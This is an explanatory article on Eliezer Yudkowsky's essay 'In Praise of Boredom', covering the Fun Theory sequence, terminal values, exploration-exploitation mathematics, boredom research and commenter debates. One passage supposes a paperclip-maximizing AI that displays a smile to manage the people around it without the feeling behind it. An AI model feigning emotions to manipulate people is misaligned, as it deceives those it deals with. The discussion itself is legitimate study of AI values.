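# "In Praise of Boredom": Yudkowsky's argument that novelty is a human value

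## The post and the ideas it relies on

Eliezer Yudkowsky posted the short essay *In Praise of Boredom* to Overcoming Bias on 18 January 2009, when he and the economist Robin Hanson were the blog's main writers. Yudkowsky is an American writer on artificial intelligence and a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of very capable AI. His posts soon moved to LessWrong, a discussion forum he launched in early 2009, and most readers now find the essay there.

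Yudkowsky uses "boredom" to mean a preference for continually learning new things over repeating the same experience, however good. He holds that people value such novelty for its own sake, that the preference is harder to define than it looks, and that a mind would not have it just because it was intelligent. The everyday feeling of boredom is only a rough guide to it. Yudkowsky expected the brain's circuitry to rely on cruder cues, such as how predictable or effortful a task seems, but he was asking how boredom ought to work over a very long future.

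### Fun Theory

The essay is part of the Fun Theory sequence, which Yudkowsky wrote in December 2008 and January 2009. It is the thirteenth of the twenty-six posts listed in LessWrong's *The Fun Theory Sequence*. It comes after *Dunbar's Function*, which is about the size of social groups, and before *Sympathetic Minds*, which is about feeling what others feel.

The series is about what a very good long-term future would contain. Yudkowsky had in mind critics of life extension and of cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later), who, according to the guide to the series on LessWrong, routinely treat the prospect of endless boredom as a knockdown argument. LessWrong's *Fun Theory* also quotes George Orwell's related complaint that writers fill the Christian Heaven with gold, precious stones and hymns, and that it attracts nobody. Yudkowsky's concern was partly practical.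 He worried that if no one can imagine a future worth living in, people may lose the will to work for one.

The series first presents boredom as a threat, and one easy way to remove that threat is to remove the feeling. Yudkowsky had rejected this solution seven years earlier in *Singularity Fun Theory* (2002), a page on his own website. There he asked whether eternal life would be boring, named novelty as one of the major keys to fun, and ruled out any answer that relied on switching off a mind's ability to notice repetition. *In Praise of Boredom* goes further and treats the capacity to be bored as one of the things most worth keeping.

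The arguments of Fun Theory appeal to what readers would want, on reflection, for themselves and for others. Yudkowsky offers no survey or experiment. A reader who thinks it over and would still be happy with the repetition rejects a premise of his argument rather than misunderstanding it.

The same guide explains the connection with AI. Working through the details of a good life shows how many separate things contribute to it, and therefore how poor a galaxy would probably look if a machine with randomly chosen goals arranged it. LessWrong files the series under the complexity of value, the claim that human values cannot be reduced to one or a few simple rules. Boredom is one of Yudkowsky's main examples of this complexity.

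### Sympathy, boredom and consciousness

The essay opens with a short list of the most important human qualities, with sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top. Yudkowsky calls making such a list "a fool's errand", because human nature is immensely complicated and nobody knows how the rest of our moral sense would change if we lost a single emotion.

He has two tests for including a quality on the list. If the future lost just that quality, it would lose most of its expected value (the value of each possible outcome, weighted by its probability). And if an alien species had independently evolved just the few qualities on the list, we might want to be friends with it. The second test is much harder to pass, because losing any one of dozens of qualities could ruin the future, but very few qualities could make us want to befriend a species with so little else in common with us.

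Yudkowsky explained the order of the list the next day, in *Sympathetic Minds*. Aliens without sympathy might trade with us, and might keep treaties for fear of reprisal, but they would only ever see us as means to their ends, even if they shared our taste for novelty. *In Praise of Boredom* is only about boredom and does not separately defend consciousness.

### The vocabulary of goals

The argument depends on a distinction Yudkowsky drew in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007). In his example, a person who wants chocolate knows that the supermarket a mile away sells it, and pockets the car keys. Then the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate there, and the person takes the keys back out. The keys had instrumental value, since the person wanted them only as a way to get something else. The chocolate had terminal value because the person wanted it for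 its own sake.

The example suggests that any desire can be tested by taking away its further consequences and seeing whether it survives. Yudkowsky thinks the desire for novelty would survive, because people would still want new things to learn even if the learning had no further use. But he admits that people are bad at reading their own values. Wanting to ban guns and wanting to save lives feel like the same kind of wanting, although the first is usually a means to the second. Imagined dilemmas can help people tell these apart, but they can also mislead. So showing that novelty is a terminal value will be harder than the chocolate example suggests.

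One terminal value can also outweigh another. A person who wants to save a sister's life for its own sake would still hold back if saving her would destroy the Earth. Similarly, people can value novelty for its own sake and still spend many evenings on something familiar.

An expected utility maximizer is an agent that always picks the action with the highest probability-weighted score on its goals. Yudkowsky's example is again the sister, who now has pneumonia. Let her survival score 1 and her death 0, and suppose that she has a 90% chance of living with penicillin and a 30% chance without it. The expected utility of an action *A* is the sum, over every possible outcome *O*, of the outcome's utility times its probability given the action:

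EU(*A*) = Σ U(*O*) × P(*O* | *A*)

Penicillin scores 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9, and doing nothing scores 1 × 0.3 + 0 × 0.7 = 0.3, so the agent gives the penicillin. Yudkowsky presents this as a sketch, since no real system could work through every possible action this way. The sketch clearly separates the agent's terminal values, which are all in U, from its beliefs about the world, which are all in P. If the agent learns that penicillin is poisonous, P changes and the penicillin loses its instrumental value, but U stays the same.

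A paperclip maximizer is a hypothetical AI whose only terminal value is the number of paperclips. It could be extremely clever and make elaborate plans, but a bicycle would matter to it only as steel for making paperclips. In *Sympathetic Minds*, Yudkowsky adds that such a machine might display a smile when it made paperclips, if that helped it manage the people around it, without the feeling a smile expresses. Because the machine does everything else as a means to one simple goal, the example is useful for asking which human habits would still appear in a mind that had no liking for them.

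Yudkowsky warns readers against concluding that every intelligent agent must get bored now and then. Curiosity looks like a good candidate for a value all such agents would share, because any agent with incomplete knowledge must somehow choose between exploration, which means trying untested options, and exploitation, which means using the best option found so far. Someone with a favourite restaurant faces this trade-off every time they eat out. Going back exploits what they know. Exploring the new place across the road risks a bad dinner, but if it turns out to be better, they gain on every later visit.

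Orgasmium is hypothetical matter arranged only to produce pleasure, with no variety or other content. As a familiar example, a person could keep the pleasure of a good meal but remove the food, and then the taste, until only the pleasure was left. In *Singularity Fun Theory*, Yudkowsky called this the least enlightened way to carry the joys of eating into a future without bodies. If pleasure is all that matters, however, orgasmium is the best possible use of a galaxy. In the boredom essay, aliens who don't fear life becoming too simple and repetitive might end up with orgasmium.

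### Godshatter

Yudkowsky uses an earlier post, *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), to explain why people would want novelty for its own sake and not only because it is useful. The word "godshatter" comes from a novel by Vernor Vinge.

Natural selection favours only genes that leave more copies of themselves. But an animal cannot work out that sugary food in autumn becomes fat, that the fat will see it through the winter, and that surviving the winter lets it mate in spring. If apples taste good, the animal will eat them without understanding how they help it reproduce. Such rewards are tied closely to behaviour and only distantly to reproduction. Animals evolved many of them, for eating, nesting, sex and helping siblings. When human ancestors became able to reason about distant consequences, they used that ability to get more of the rewards they already had.

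The desires therefore persist even when they no longer have the effects for which selection favoured them. Yudkowsky's usual example is that people enjoy sex with birth control even though they know it prevents reproduction. He describes a single goal splintered into a thousand desires, and counts a taste for novelty among them. Selection may have favoured that taste because it made people explore as well as exploit, but he says we now explore for its own sake.

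At this point the boredom essay relies only on the premise that people do not literally pursue the spread of their genes and regularly trade it off against other things. That premise is fairly safe. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Nate Soares, who later wrote a book with Yudkowsky, hoped that nobody would dispute it. He allowed more room for argument about a second claim, that a future would not be very good if an AI's objectives included goodness only in the way that human values include genetic fitness.

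The example of sex doesn't show that novelty works the same way. Birth control is a clear case because people knowingly prevent pregnancy and still want sex. Learning is almost never separated so clearly from its uses, though doing a crossword and throwing it away comes close.

### What counts as new

The essay's starting definition of novelty comes from *Complex Novelty* (2008), the third post on the list. Yudkowsky begins that post with Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* who lives as software and can rewrite his own tastes. Peer has written more than three hundred comic operas and contributed new results to group theory. Now he is perfectly content carving table legs and has finished 162,329 of them. Yudkowsky finds the passage horrifying. He objects that Peer learned nothing from the last leg that he had not already learned from the 162,328 before it.

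The boredom essay borrows the rule behind that objection, that an activity is old, and therefore boring, if it gives you no new insight. Learning is fun, as Yudkowsky puts it, but it also uses up fun. His other example in *Complex Novelty*, the Rubik's Cube, shows how the rule applies by degrees. A person solving a first cube discovers, among other things, that a fixed sequence of moves can swap a few pieces and leave the rest nearly undisturbed. A second scrambled cube may still be difficult and worth doing, but that idea is no longer surprising. A larger cube brings back only some of the surprise.

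One commenter replied that Yudkowsky was underrating table legs, because the carver might find something crawling in the wood of the 89,402nd and have to rethink everything he knew about them. The reply is half a joke, but it helps show that the rule measures what the carver learns. A leg that overturns his theory teaches him something, so it counts as new by Yudkowsky's own standard. Carving becomes boring when he has nothing left to learn from it, which depends on him as much as on the wood.

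Wanting a steady supply of new things would be a curse if the supply were bound to run out. Yudkowsky argues in the same post that it need not, because each insight makes some older problems too easy but also makes some previously impossible ones solvable. He calls this a reason for hope, but doesn't call it conclusive. *In Praise of Boredom* assumes that the supply will last.

### The argument in four claims

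The essay is informal and moves quickly between examples, but its argument comes down to four claims:

1. People value novelty terminally. Whatever use curiosity had for their ancestors, they now want new things to learn even when the learning leads to nothing else.
2. The novelty they value is of a particular kind. It is mid-level novelty, meaning newness in activities and ideas, as opposed to the basic processes beneath them or the lasting values and ways of thinking above them.
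3. Intelligence alone does not produce that value. A paperclip maximizer would search for better methods only while the search promised more paperclips. Yudkowsky and Soares still defend this claim in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.
4. A future without it would be worth little, even if the other things that people care about survived. Eleven days after the boredom essay, in *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky made a much broader claim of this kind about human values in general.

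## Which repetitions should be boring

Yudkowsky's claim that people want mid-level novelty depends on a definition of boredom that he builds in stages. *In Praise of Boredom* starts from the rule in *Complex Novelty* that whatever gives you no new insight is boring.

Breathing is a problem for this rule. You repeat the same motions for decades and will learn nothing from the next breath, but you wouldn't want to get bored with breathing. To readers who insist that they are sick of it, Yudkowsky replies that a mind running on a computer wouldn't want to get bored with switching transistors. Obeying the same laws of physics every day is just as repetitive and harmless.

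He therefore exempts two kinds of repetition. One is a process so basic, or with so few possible variations, that nobody could avoid repeating it, provided that other, non-boring activities depend on it. Breathing and cell division are examples. Pressing a single button all day also allows very little variation, but it is not exempt if nothing worthwhile depends on it.

The other exemption is for lasting values and ways of thinking, which can stay fixed and still leave immense room for variety in what a person does with them. Yudkowsky imagines someone working out the true laws of physics who suddenly gets bored with changing beliefs in response to observation. It feels like playing the same video game over and over, so this person decides to believe anything posted on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Getting bored with learning from observation would end the discoveries. Caring about sentient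 minds rather than paperclips is exempt for the same reason.

Novelty therefore belongs at a middle level, that of things like games, problems, theories and works of art. Yudkowsky says that, to a first approximation, something is novel if it has a learnable element that your previous insights don't cover.

This rule is about how boredom should work, so a counterexample would be a repetition in the middle that people still endorse after thinking it over, or a new insight they could happily do without. A person who finds physics dull and slot machines gripping doesn't contradict the rule.

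### Could one exemption do the work of two?

The commenter Emile thought breathing needed no special treatment. Like jumping in Super Mario Brothers, it doesn't bore people because it is only a means to something else. Driving is complicated and allows plenty of variation, yet it need not be boring if you do it without thinking on your way somewhere. A follow-up comment suggested a single class of unconscious activities that serve a further goal, which would include both breathing and the mechanics of thought, such as retrieving memories. Another commenter simplified this to a rule that anything that works towards your goal is exempt from boredom, so there is no need to talk about levels.

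The shortest version is too broad because it exempts any repetition that serves a goal. Assembly-line work serves a goal and can be extremely dull. The commenter's own example is a repetitive job in finance that people keep for the pay, but people can stay for the pay and still be bored. Under this version, someone whose only goal was to have fun could also replay one exciting video game level forever, since every replay would serve that goal.

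Emile's version is better because it also requires the activity to be unconscious. Yudkowsky's exemption for low-level processes already includes part of the idea, since those processes must support something else. But Emile's version doesn't fit values. A person who cares about other minds for their own sake isn't doing so as a means to anything, and is often fully aware of caring.

### What counts as the same

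Yudkowsky's main example of a repetition that ought to be boring is playing one level of Super Mario Brothers until the end of time. He says it would still be the same thing over and over even if the game slightly changed the shade of its pixels on each run. The player learns nothing about the game from the new shade.

His next example is a sentient version of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. At first it cannot see its own workings. It meets new opponents, reaches new positions and is never bored. Then it becomes able to watch its program run, and in every game it sees itself evaluate a position, sort the possible moves, extend the best one by a step and start again.

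Yudkowsky admits to a "small unreasonable fear" that if he fully understood intelligence, nothing would feel new to him, but he doesn't expect this to happen. Knowing roughly what the brain does is different from watching every step, and he hasn't tired of learning even though he already knows the theory of how evidence should change beliefs. A mind that could edit itself might also exempt its own basic algorithms from boredom, or stop perceiving them. One commenter added that knowing how intelligence searches doesn't tell you what it will find, because the things it discovers are out in the world.

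When the program looked inside, it found a description under which all its games were alike, but the chess itself had not changed. Whether two activities count as the same almost always depends on how broadly we describe them, so to make a rule against repetition, we have to specify which description matters. We can call the right one "mid-level", but we can't find it from that label alone.

Yudkowsky's aliens show what happens when the setting is different:

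- Aliens with no preference for novelty might all play the most exciting level of the most exciting game ever discovered, again and again, while non-sentient AIs did the tedious work of looking for a better one.
- Aliens with a narrower idea of sameness might be satisfied by the recoloured pixels. They would not be bored, but to us most of their civilization would be doing one thing repeatedly. Yudkowsky writes "human::same", borrowing a notation from programming, to make clear that he means sameness by human standards.
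- Aliens with a stricter boredom than ours might look at one day in one human life and never bother with the rest of us. We would find their civilization needlessly chaotic, because they would never play a game for long enough to get good at it.

The strict aliens are a useful check on the idea that more novelty is always better. Some insights come only after long practice, so a player who moves on too soon learns less. But when Yudkowsky calls the aliens' civilization lower in quality, he means quality as humans see it. He offers no neutral standard by which our threshold for boredom is correct, and he doesn't need one because his subject is human values.

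Yudkowsky thinks that if aliens' sense of boredom were close enough to ours, each civilization would find the other worth visiting. We would recognize the skill in their art, but it would be unlike anything we had seen.

### A formula for interest

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had posted a more exact account of novelty less than four weeks before the essay appeared. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, treats learning as compression: anyone who finds a pattern in some data can store the data in fewer bits. Interest is the rate at which that improves:

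*I*(*D*, *O*(*t*)) ∼ ∂*B*(*D*, *O*(*t*)) / ∂*t*

Here *D* is the data and *O*(*t*) is the observer at time *t*, with everything they have learned so far. *B* is the data's "beauty" to that observer, and *I* is how interesting the data are. The paper's wording makes beauty proportional to the number of bits needed to encode the data, but in its examples *B* rises as the number of bits falls. A face close to the average of those you have seen takes fewer bits to encode and counts as more beautiful.

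Suppose a record of falling apples takes 10,000 bits to store, and an observer who works out the law of gravity can store it in 1,000. The data are interesting while the number of bits needed is shrinking. They stop being interesting once it settles at 1,000, though they are as beautiful as ever.

The formula gives zero for two very different experiences. An agent that stays in a dark room soon needs almost no bits to encode what it sees, and the number stays low. An agent watching a screen of white noise keeps needing many bits because there is no pattern to find. The noise would count as highly surprising under Claude Shannon's standard measure of information, but Schmidhuber rejects that measure here and calls both experiences boring because neither allows further progress.

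This helps with the recoloured Mario level. The player soon learns any rule behind the colour changes, and random changes are just noise, so there is quickly nothing left to learn even though every run looks different. More generally, a second experience is the same as the first for a given learner if mastering the first leaves nothing to learn from the second. Sameness therefore depends on the learner, as the alien examples suggest it should.

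The formula doesn't replace the exemptions, however. It gives breathing a score of zero, which justifies no longer paying attention to it but not stopping. It also scores a pattern only by how much it compresses, so a mind could keep its score up with an endless supply of trivia. Yudkowsky's talk of "insights" suggests he wants more than that, though he doesn't say how to tell an insight from a minor regularity.

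### Is this the human concept of boredom?

Robin Hanson asked in the comments whether this was "the Eliezer concept of boring" rather than the human one. He wrote that many people are happy to keep winning the same way year after year, as long as the money, status and sex keep coming. If they want a new car every year or a promotion every two, they want it because novelty is a sign of status, not because they expect to learn anything.

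One commenter replied that these lives contain more variety than Hanson could see from a distance, and that the people living them would find anything close to video-game repetition unbearable. Another asked whether these people watched the same film every time they went to the cinema. The replies are convincing about exact repetition, but they show only that people want some variety. They don't show whether people value the learning itself, since a new car provides variety without much insight.

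Other commenters argued that people often learn without calling it learning, as football players do when they perfect a kick. One suggested that people who happily play Mario Kart, a racing game, thousands of times may be noticing finer details, just as he kept finding new things in *King Kong*. Someone answered that if "novelty" covers watching the same film repeatedly, we may need a different word. That complaint is fair, because if any repetition that people enjoy must contain hidden novelty, no behaviour could count against the claim. The commenters need an independent way to tell whether the player is still learning.

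An experiment can provide one by controlling how much there is to learn. Geana, Wilson and colleagues (2016), in *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration*, had 25 Princeton undergraduates predict numbers between 0 and 100 that a computer generated. Each student played 24 games of thirty guesses, earned more points for closer guesses, and regularly moved a slider to show how bored they were. There were three types of game:

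| What the computer did | What players could learn | Reported boredom |
|---|---|---|
| Drew numbers clustered around a fixed average | To guess closer to the average | Lowest |
| Drew every number with equal probability | Nothing | In between |
| Displayed the number before the guess | Nothing, since they only had to copy it | Highest |

Games in which players' errors changed more tended to be less boring, though this accounted for only about 26% of the variation in the ratings. The result mostly fits Schmidhuber's formula, but the formula gives both random and displayed numbers a score of zero, and the students found the displayed ones duller. They may have kept hoping to find a pattern in the random numbers. Another possible explanation comes from *Same Same but Different*, in which Wolff, Radtke and Martarelli propose that boredom occurs when people have minimized reward prediction error,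 the gap between the reward they expect and the one they get. Players get full marks every time they copy a displayed number, but their score for guessing a random one can still surprise them.

In a second experiment, Geana and colleagues let twenty students quit any game and start another, with a bonus of up to $7 for good performance. The students stayed longest in the learnable games. They were most likely to leave after a single guess when the computer displayed the answer, although copying it would have earned them a perfect score with no effort. This also counts against the idea that people don't tire of what serves their goals, because the students gave up points to get away from the best way of earning them.

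In the third experiment, forty students spent twenty minutes choosing between two simulated gambling machines. Those who expected to watch an entertaining video afterwards rated the gambling as more boring than those who expected to count the words in an article on mathematical typography. Both groups could learn the same things from the machines, so their boredom also depended on what they expected to do next.

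The participants were small groups of students from one university, and some of the reported statistics don't match the number of participants listed. For example, one test in the second experiment would need 24 people, but only 20 are listed. A lack of control might also explain part of the effect. *Perceptions of Control Influence Feelings of Boredom* (2021) describes a study in which people either always won or always lost at rock, paper, scissors. It presents the results as evidence about control, but notes that they could equally be about information, because neither group had anything to learn.

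Two 2025 studies support the general link. *A reduced perception of sensory information is linked with elevated boredom* tested people with and without attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder and found that the more information they perceived in a stimulus, the less it bored them. *Leveling up fun* adapted the number game to use five levels of difficulty, with no performance bonus so that people played purely for entertainment. Its full title lists learning progress, expectations and success as influences on enjoyment.

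Psychologists also use "boredom" more narrowly than Yudkowsky does. The review *Boredom and curiosity* (2024) distinguishes boredom, which pushes people away from situations with little information, from curiosity, which draws them towards a particular source of information. It compares boredom to hunger and curiosity to appetite. Yudkowsky's "boredom" includes both motives.

The psychologist James Danckert and the philosopher Andreas Elpidorou doubt that novelty is enough to explain boredom. *In search of boredom* (2023), their paper, describes it as a signal that a person's mental engagement has left a "Goldilocks" zone between too low and too high. People monitor their level of engagement and compare it with the level they want. This would explain why new material can be boring when it is overwhelming, and why a familiar activity can be absorbing. It also allows for the effect of expectations.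 In one study they cite, people left with only their thoughts were more bored in a room containing things like a half-finished Lego puzzle, which they had to leave alone, than in an empty room.

Most of this concerns how the emotion works, so Yudkowsky could accept it without changing his rule. But one of Danckert and Elpidorou's examples, regular family meals, is harder to reconcile with the rule. These meals can be meaningful without being new, and many people would endorse them on reflection. A commenter on the essay had made a similar point about sexual fidelity, where people may actively value not getting bored. Both examples belong to the middle level, where, under his rule, we should look for novelty.

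Yudkowsky could answer that the conversation at dinner changes from night to night, which is true for many families. He could also say that the meal is part of a family's identity and so falls under the exemption for lasting values. But that exemption would then cover ordinary activities as well as ways of thinking, and we would have to know which repetitions people value before we could use the rule to decide which ones should be boring.

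## Whether any intelligent agent would get bored

*In Praise of Boredom* argues that an intelligent agent would not necessarily get bored. Every agent with incomplete knowledge faces a trade-off between exploration and exploitation, but human boredom is only one way of exploring, and an ideal agent could explore in other ways.

The tempting conclusion mixes up three claims:

- Intelligent agents explore.
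- Intelligent agents feel boredom, an unpleasant state that pushes them away from repetition.
- Intelligent agents value novelty terminally.

Yudkowsky accepts that agents explore while they have something useful to find out, but he denies that they must therefore feel boredom or hold novelty as a terminal value. Once novelty is no longer useful, only an agent that values it for its own sake has a reason to keep producing it.

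Yudkowsky's example is the paperclip maximizer. He expects it to use some resources to look for better ways to make paperclips or harvest material from stars, and the rest to harvest and manufacture with the most efficient methods it knows at the time. Early research is especially useful because each improvement applies to all the work still to come. As the improvements get smaller, the machine does less research and more manufacturing, until it is repeating one method almost all the time. It may not even need many trials, since ruling out a bad method by abstract reasoning can take fewer resources than building it.

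### A trial that pays for itself

In a constructed example of this reasoning, an agent has *N* rounds left and two options. The known option yields a reward of 0.6 per round. The untried option has a 20% chance of always yielding 1.0 per round and an 80% chance of always yielding 0.3, and one trial reveals which.

If the agent tries the new option first, it either keeps it for all *N* rounds or goes back to the known option after one bad round. Its expected total is

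0.2 × 1.0*N* + 0.8 × (0.3 + 0.6(*N* − 1)) = 0.68*N* − 0.24

If the agent never tries the new option, it gets 0.6*N* over the *N* remaining rounds. The trial is therefore worthwhile when *N* is greater than 3. With 100 rounds left, trying the new option first yields 67.76 on average, compared with 60 for never trying it. Whether the new option turns out better or worse, the agent knows everything relevant after trying it once and never explores again.

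Adding more options changes this less than one might expect. Suppose the supply of untried options is endless, and each has the same independent odds. An agent with a long future will keep sampling until it finds one that pays 1.0, which takes five trials on average and at most twenty about 99% of the time. It then stops sampling, because none of the endlessly many untried options can pay more than 1.0. It would continue if there were always a reasonable chance of a worthwhile improvement.

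### When exploration stops

Mathematicians call choices like these bandit problems, after an old nickname for slot machines. In the 1970s, John Gittins proved that the best policy for some of these problems is to score each option using only what the agent knows about that option, and always pick the one with the highest score. The score includes both the likely payoff and the benefit of what the agent might learn. His result applies when the options are independent, an option changes only when the agent tries it, and each round's reward counts for a fixed fraction less than the previous round's.

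So exploration can end for good. If the option with the highest score has a fixed, known payoff, choosing it teaches the agent nothing, so no scores change and the agent keeps choosing it forever. The agent may even have rejected a better option, because further testing was likely to lose more payoff than it gained.

Some good rules never stop exploring completely. One is the upper confidence bound rule, which Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues (2021), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs*, use to illustrate the value of exploring. It adds a bonus to each option's average payoff:

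bonus = √(2 ln *n* / *n*ᵢ)

Here *n* is the total number of trials so far and *n*ᵢ is the number of times the agent has tried option *i*. The bonus of a neglected option grows slowly, so the agent always returns to it eventually, but less and less often, and the share of its time spent exploring shrinks towards zero. If two options have payoffs between 0 and 1 and one is worse by 0.3 on average, the formula implies that the agent will pick the worse one roughly 160 times in the first 10,000 trials and only about 300 times in the first million.

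The result is different if payoffs change while the agent isn't looking. In an example from Agrawal and colleagues, one option always pays 1. The other starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 each round with equal probability. An agent that sticks with the steady option becomes less and less certain about the other. After 100 rounds, the drifting payoff is typically about 10 away from zero, and there is nearly an even chance that it beats the steady one. Checking takes only one round and could improve many later ones. Eventually the agent checks, switches if the payoff is high enough, and otherwise goes back. But the payoff keeps drifting, so the better option can change after any check.

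Whether exploration ends depends on the environment as well as the agent. A paperclip maximizer doesn't have to keep checking whether the laws of physics have changed, but it might have to watch for rivals or damaged equipment. Even then, permanent exploration need not look like mid-level novelty, since the agent in the drifting example checks the same two options forever.

### Curiosity without the feeling

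Yudkowsky and Soares restated the argument in 2025, in the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It. They argue that an agent can get the benefits of curiosity by estimating the value of information, which is how much knowing something would improve its later decisions.

The constructed example already contains such an estimate. The untried option's expected payoff on the first round is only 0.44, less than the known option's 0.6. But the trial also brings a 20% chance of earning an extra 0.4 on each of the remaining *N* − 1 rounds, which is worth 0.08(*N* − 1). Agrawal and colleagues write the total value of an action as

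*Q*ᵥₒᵢ = *Q* + VOI

where *Q* is the action's value given what the agent knows now and VOI is the value of the information it brings. Here the total is 0.44 + 0.08(*N* − 1), which exceeds 0.6 when *N* is greater than 3, as before.

One objection is that some benefits are too hard to foresee. Someone might dig at an odd patch of earth out of curiosity and find buried treasure, when no calculation would have justified digging. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a mind could notice that apparently pointless investigations sometimes turn out to be useful, and adopt a policy of doing them. It might always look into strange squawking from the bathroom, but dig up discoloured ground only when digging takes little effort. They also doubt that human curiosity is well tuned. For a long time people were satisfied with the idea that an angry Thor caused lightning, and the far more useful mathematical explanation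 often bores students.

An AI that already investigated as much as was worthwhile would have no reason to give itself a love of discovery. Yudkowsky and Soares compare doing so to taking a pill that makes you delighted whenever you open a car door. You open car doors to get in and go somewhere, and the pill wouldn't help with that. It might leave you opening and closing the door without getting in. They think an AI that started out with a basic curiosity drive might well replace it with a more efficient calculation.

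Yudkowsky's largest example is a superintelligence that wants to eat tasty cheesecake. It can't calculate the best cheesecake in advance, so it has to experiment. Given a billion galaxies, it might spend its first million years using up one of them to try every plausible kind, never eating exactly the same cheesecake twice. Once the expected improvements had become infinitesimal, it would turn all the other galaxies into the best recipe found and eat that until the end of time. It would also have used the first galaxy to explore any technology that might help, so its technology would not have stagnated through lack of imagination.

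This strategy is best only if the AI cares about the number of cheesecakes weighted by their tastiness, the tastiness stays the same once the AI has learned it, and the AI's preferences don't include a penalty for repetition. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a real AI's preferences to be wildly complex. Such an AI could produce much variety as a by-product of having many goals. The cheesecake example shows that intelligence doesn't supply a taste for variety, but it doesn't show how repetitive the results of a more complicated set of goals would be.

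### Tyler's objection

Tim Tyler, a regular critic in the comments, argued that boredom is a universal instrumental value, one useful to agents with almost any goal. An efficient searcher avoids sampling the same area repeatedly, and Tyler saw this as the main behavioural sign of boredom. Getting stuck in a loop is a common way to fail, so capable agents will learn to avoid it. He thought Yudkowsky's optimizer never got bored only because it had exhausted its search space, which was a feature of the example and not of efficient optimizers in general.

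An agent can stop exploring long before it runs out of things to explore. In the version with endless options, the agent stops after about five trials because more searching is no longer worthwhile. Tyler's own example also shows how different this kind of boredom is from ours. A gold-mining agent, he wrote, would never get bored with digging holes but would get bored with unprofitable scientific research, while many people would want the reverse.

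Yudkowsky replied in a 2011 interview where, by Tyler's account, he agreed that ideal decision makers would converge on one solution to the trade-off between exploration and exploitation, but said that this solution leads to a future we would regard as boring and worthless. So even if we call the solution a kind of boredom, it doesn't protect what we care about. In a forum thread he wrote that the mathematics "does not give you anything like humanlike boredom". Tyler complained that he gave little argument for this. The paperclip and cheesecake examples provide one, though they depend on goals for which one best method can be repeated indefinitely.

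Tyler also said, reasonably, that it made no difference whether such agents felt bored, since the dispute was about the kind of future they would create. His best point is that exploration could last a very long time, because spreading through a galaxy involves experiments on an enormous scale. The bandit results set no date for exploration to end, and the cheesecake eater explores for a million years. But the agent would explore only what might help with its goal, and the repetition afterwards could last far longer.

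He also argued that our own civilization maximizes entropy (roughly, disorder), which hardly sounds more interesting than making paperclips. Another commenter replied that people are trying to have fun and increase entropy only as a side effect, much as cows produce methane without aiming to.

### Competition and better search

A commenter on *Value is Fragile* gave a different reason to expect boredom to survive. He thought Yudkowsky's argument worked only for an AI that gains power so quickly that it has no competitors. Where competition continues, he argued, intelligent agents keep changing the environment, and an agent that stops learning loses its power. He said that spiders, sea urchins and most fish seem to tolerate monotony, while parrots, dogs and cats suffer from it. The animals that get bored tend to have bigger brains and longer lives, and to live in more varied conditions, where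 learning is worth the resources it takes. He concluded that we should study how to keep competition going instead of trying to write down human values for a machine.

The evidence from animals is weak because he judged whether they minded boredom largely by how much they moved. The general point is stronger because rivals who change their strategies make payoffs drift, and the agent in the example with drifting payoffs has to keep exploring.

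The AI researcher Beren Millidge made a broader version of the argument in December 2025, in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*. Millidge describes play and curiosity as simple exploration drives that many animals share, and suggests that competition among many AIs could produce values we would recognize. One of his several conditions is limited computing power, because he thinks values such as not stealing are rules of thumb for agents that can't work out the consequences each time. Agents with enough computing power could work them out and might have no such values. His example concerns cooperation, but the same reasoning applies to curiosity.

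One reply to the talk distinguishes caring about something for its own sake from having a useful habit. The commenter had used one kind of appointment calendar for five years, then switched after hearing about a better kind. Curiosity that an AI picked up as a habit would be just as easy to drop. A sufficiently strategic AI could work out when to explore, which would be no harder for it than quantum mechanics. Competition would then reward exploring, but it would favour enjoying exploration only in agents that did worse without the enjoyment. Animals were such agents when curiosity evolved, but it is much less clear that advanced AIs would be, or that competition would last. Millidge himself expects the chance of a single dominant mind to grow over time.

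Another commenter argued that boredom approximates the best possible search algorithm, so a superintelligence would have "better boredom". He cited Lévy flights, search paths that mix many short moves with occasional long ones, and said that fruit flies and the coast guard both use them because they are mathematically optimal. But they are optimal only in some conditions, such as when targets are scarce and the searcher has little idea where they are. And if boredom is an approximation, a better searcher has less reason to keep the parts that differ from the ideal. One of those parts is the desire for novelty for its own sake, which continues after the search has stopped being useful.

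The same commenter suggested that a paperclip maximizer might never run out of interesting mathematics. Some problems are undecidable, meaning that no single procedure can solve every case, and some of these might matter for making paperclips. Someone replied that an agent can often avoid such problems or solve only the cases it needs. In games that people or computers can play almost perfectly, variety tends to shrink as skill grows. Moderately skilled players use many distinct strategies, but a perfect strategy leaves little reason to try another. The replier cited *Elden Ring*, a video game with hours of challenges that expert players had learned to finish in under seven minutes, mostly by running through a few doors and twitching in place. Finding that route may be fascinating, but repeating it is not. This is suggestive evidence about fixed games, but it applies less well to contests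 in which opponents or rules keep changing.

### What boredom does in people

Human boredom might be an estimate of the value of exploring. Agrawal and colleagues propose that it tracks opportunity cost, or what you give up by continuing your present task. As you master a task, you have less to learn from it, and you become less certain about what you are missing elsewhere. Boredom therefore grows with time even if the task is as rewarding as ever. This would also explain why the students in Geana's experiment found gambling more boring when they expected an entertaining video afterwards.

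Some further evidence suggests that boredom goes with a search for information. In *Experienced entropy drives choice behavior in a boring decision-making task*, people chose repeatedly between two options, one with more monotonous stimuli than the other. They developed a bias against the more monotonous option, and this bias correlated with how bored they said they were. The variety in the sequence each person had experienced helped predict their choices.

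Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought boredom was a poor example of a basic human value because it serves other values. It makes people explore, which helps them earn a living, show their abilities and form relationships. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI designed like the brain, replied that everything from friendship to avoiding pain is instrumental in evolutionary terms. He argued that within a person's lifetime, boredom is unpleasant in itself and therefore part of the brain's reward function, the built-in system that makes some experiences rewarding and others not.

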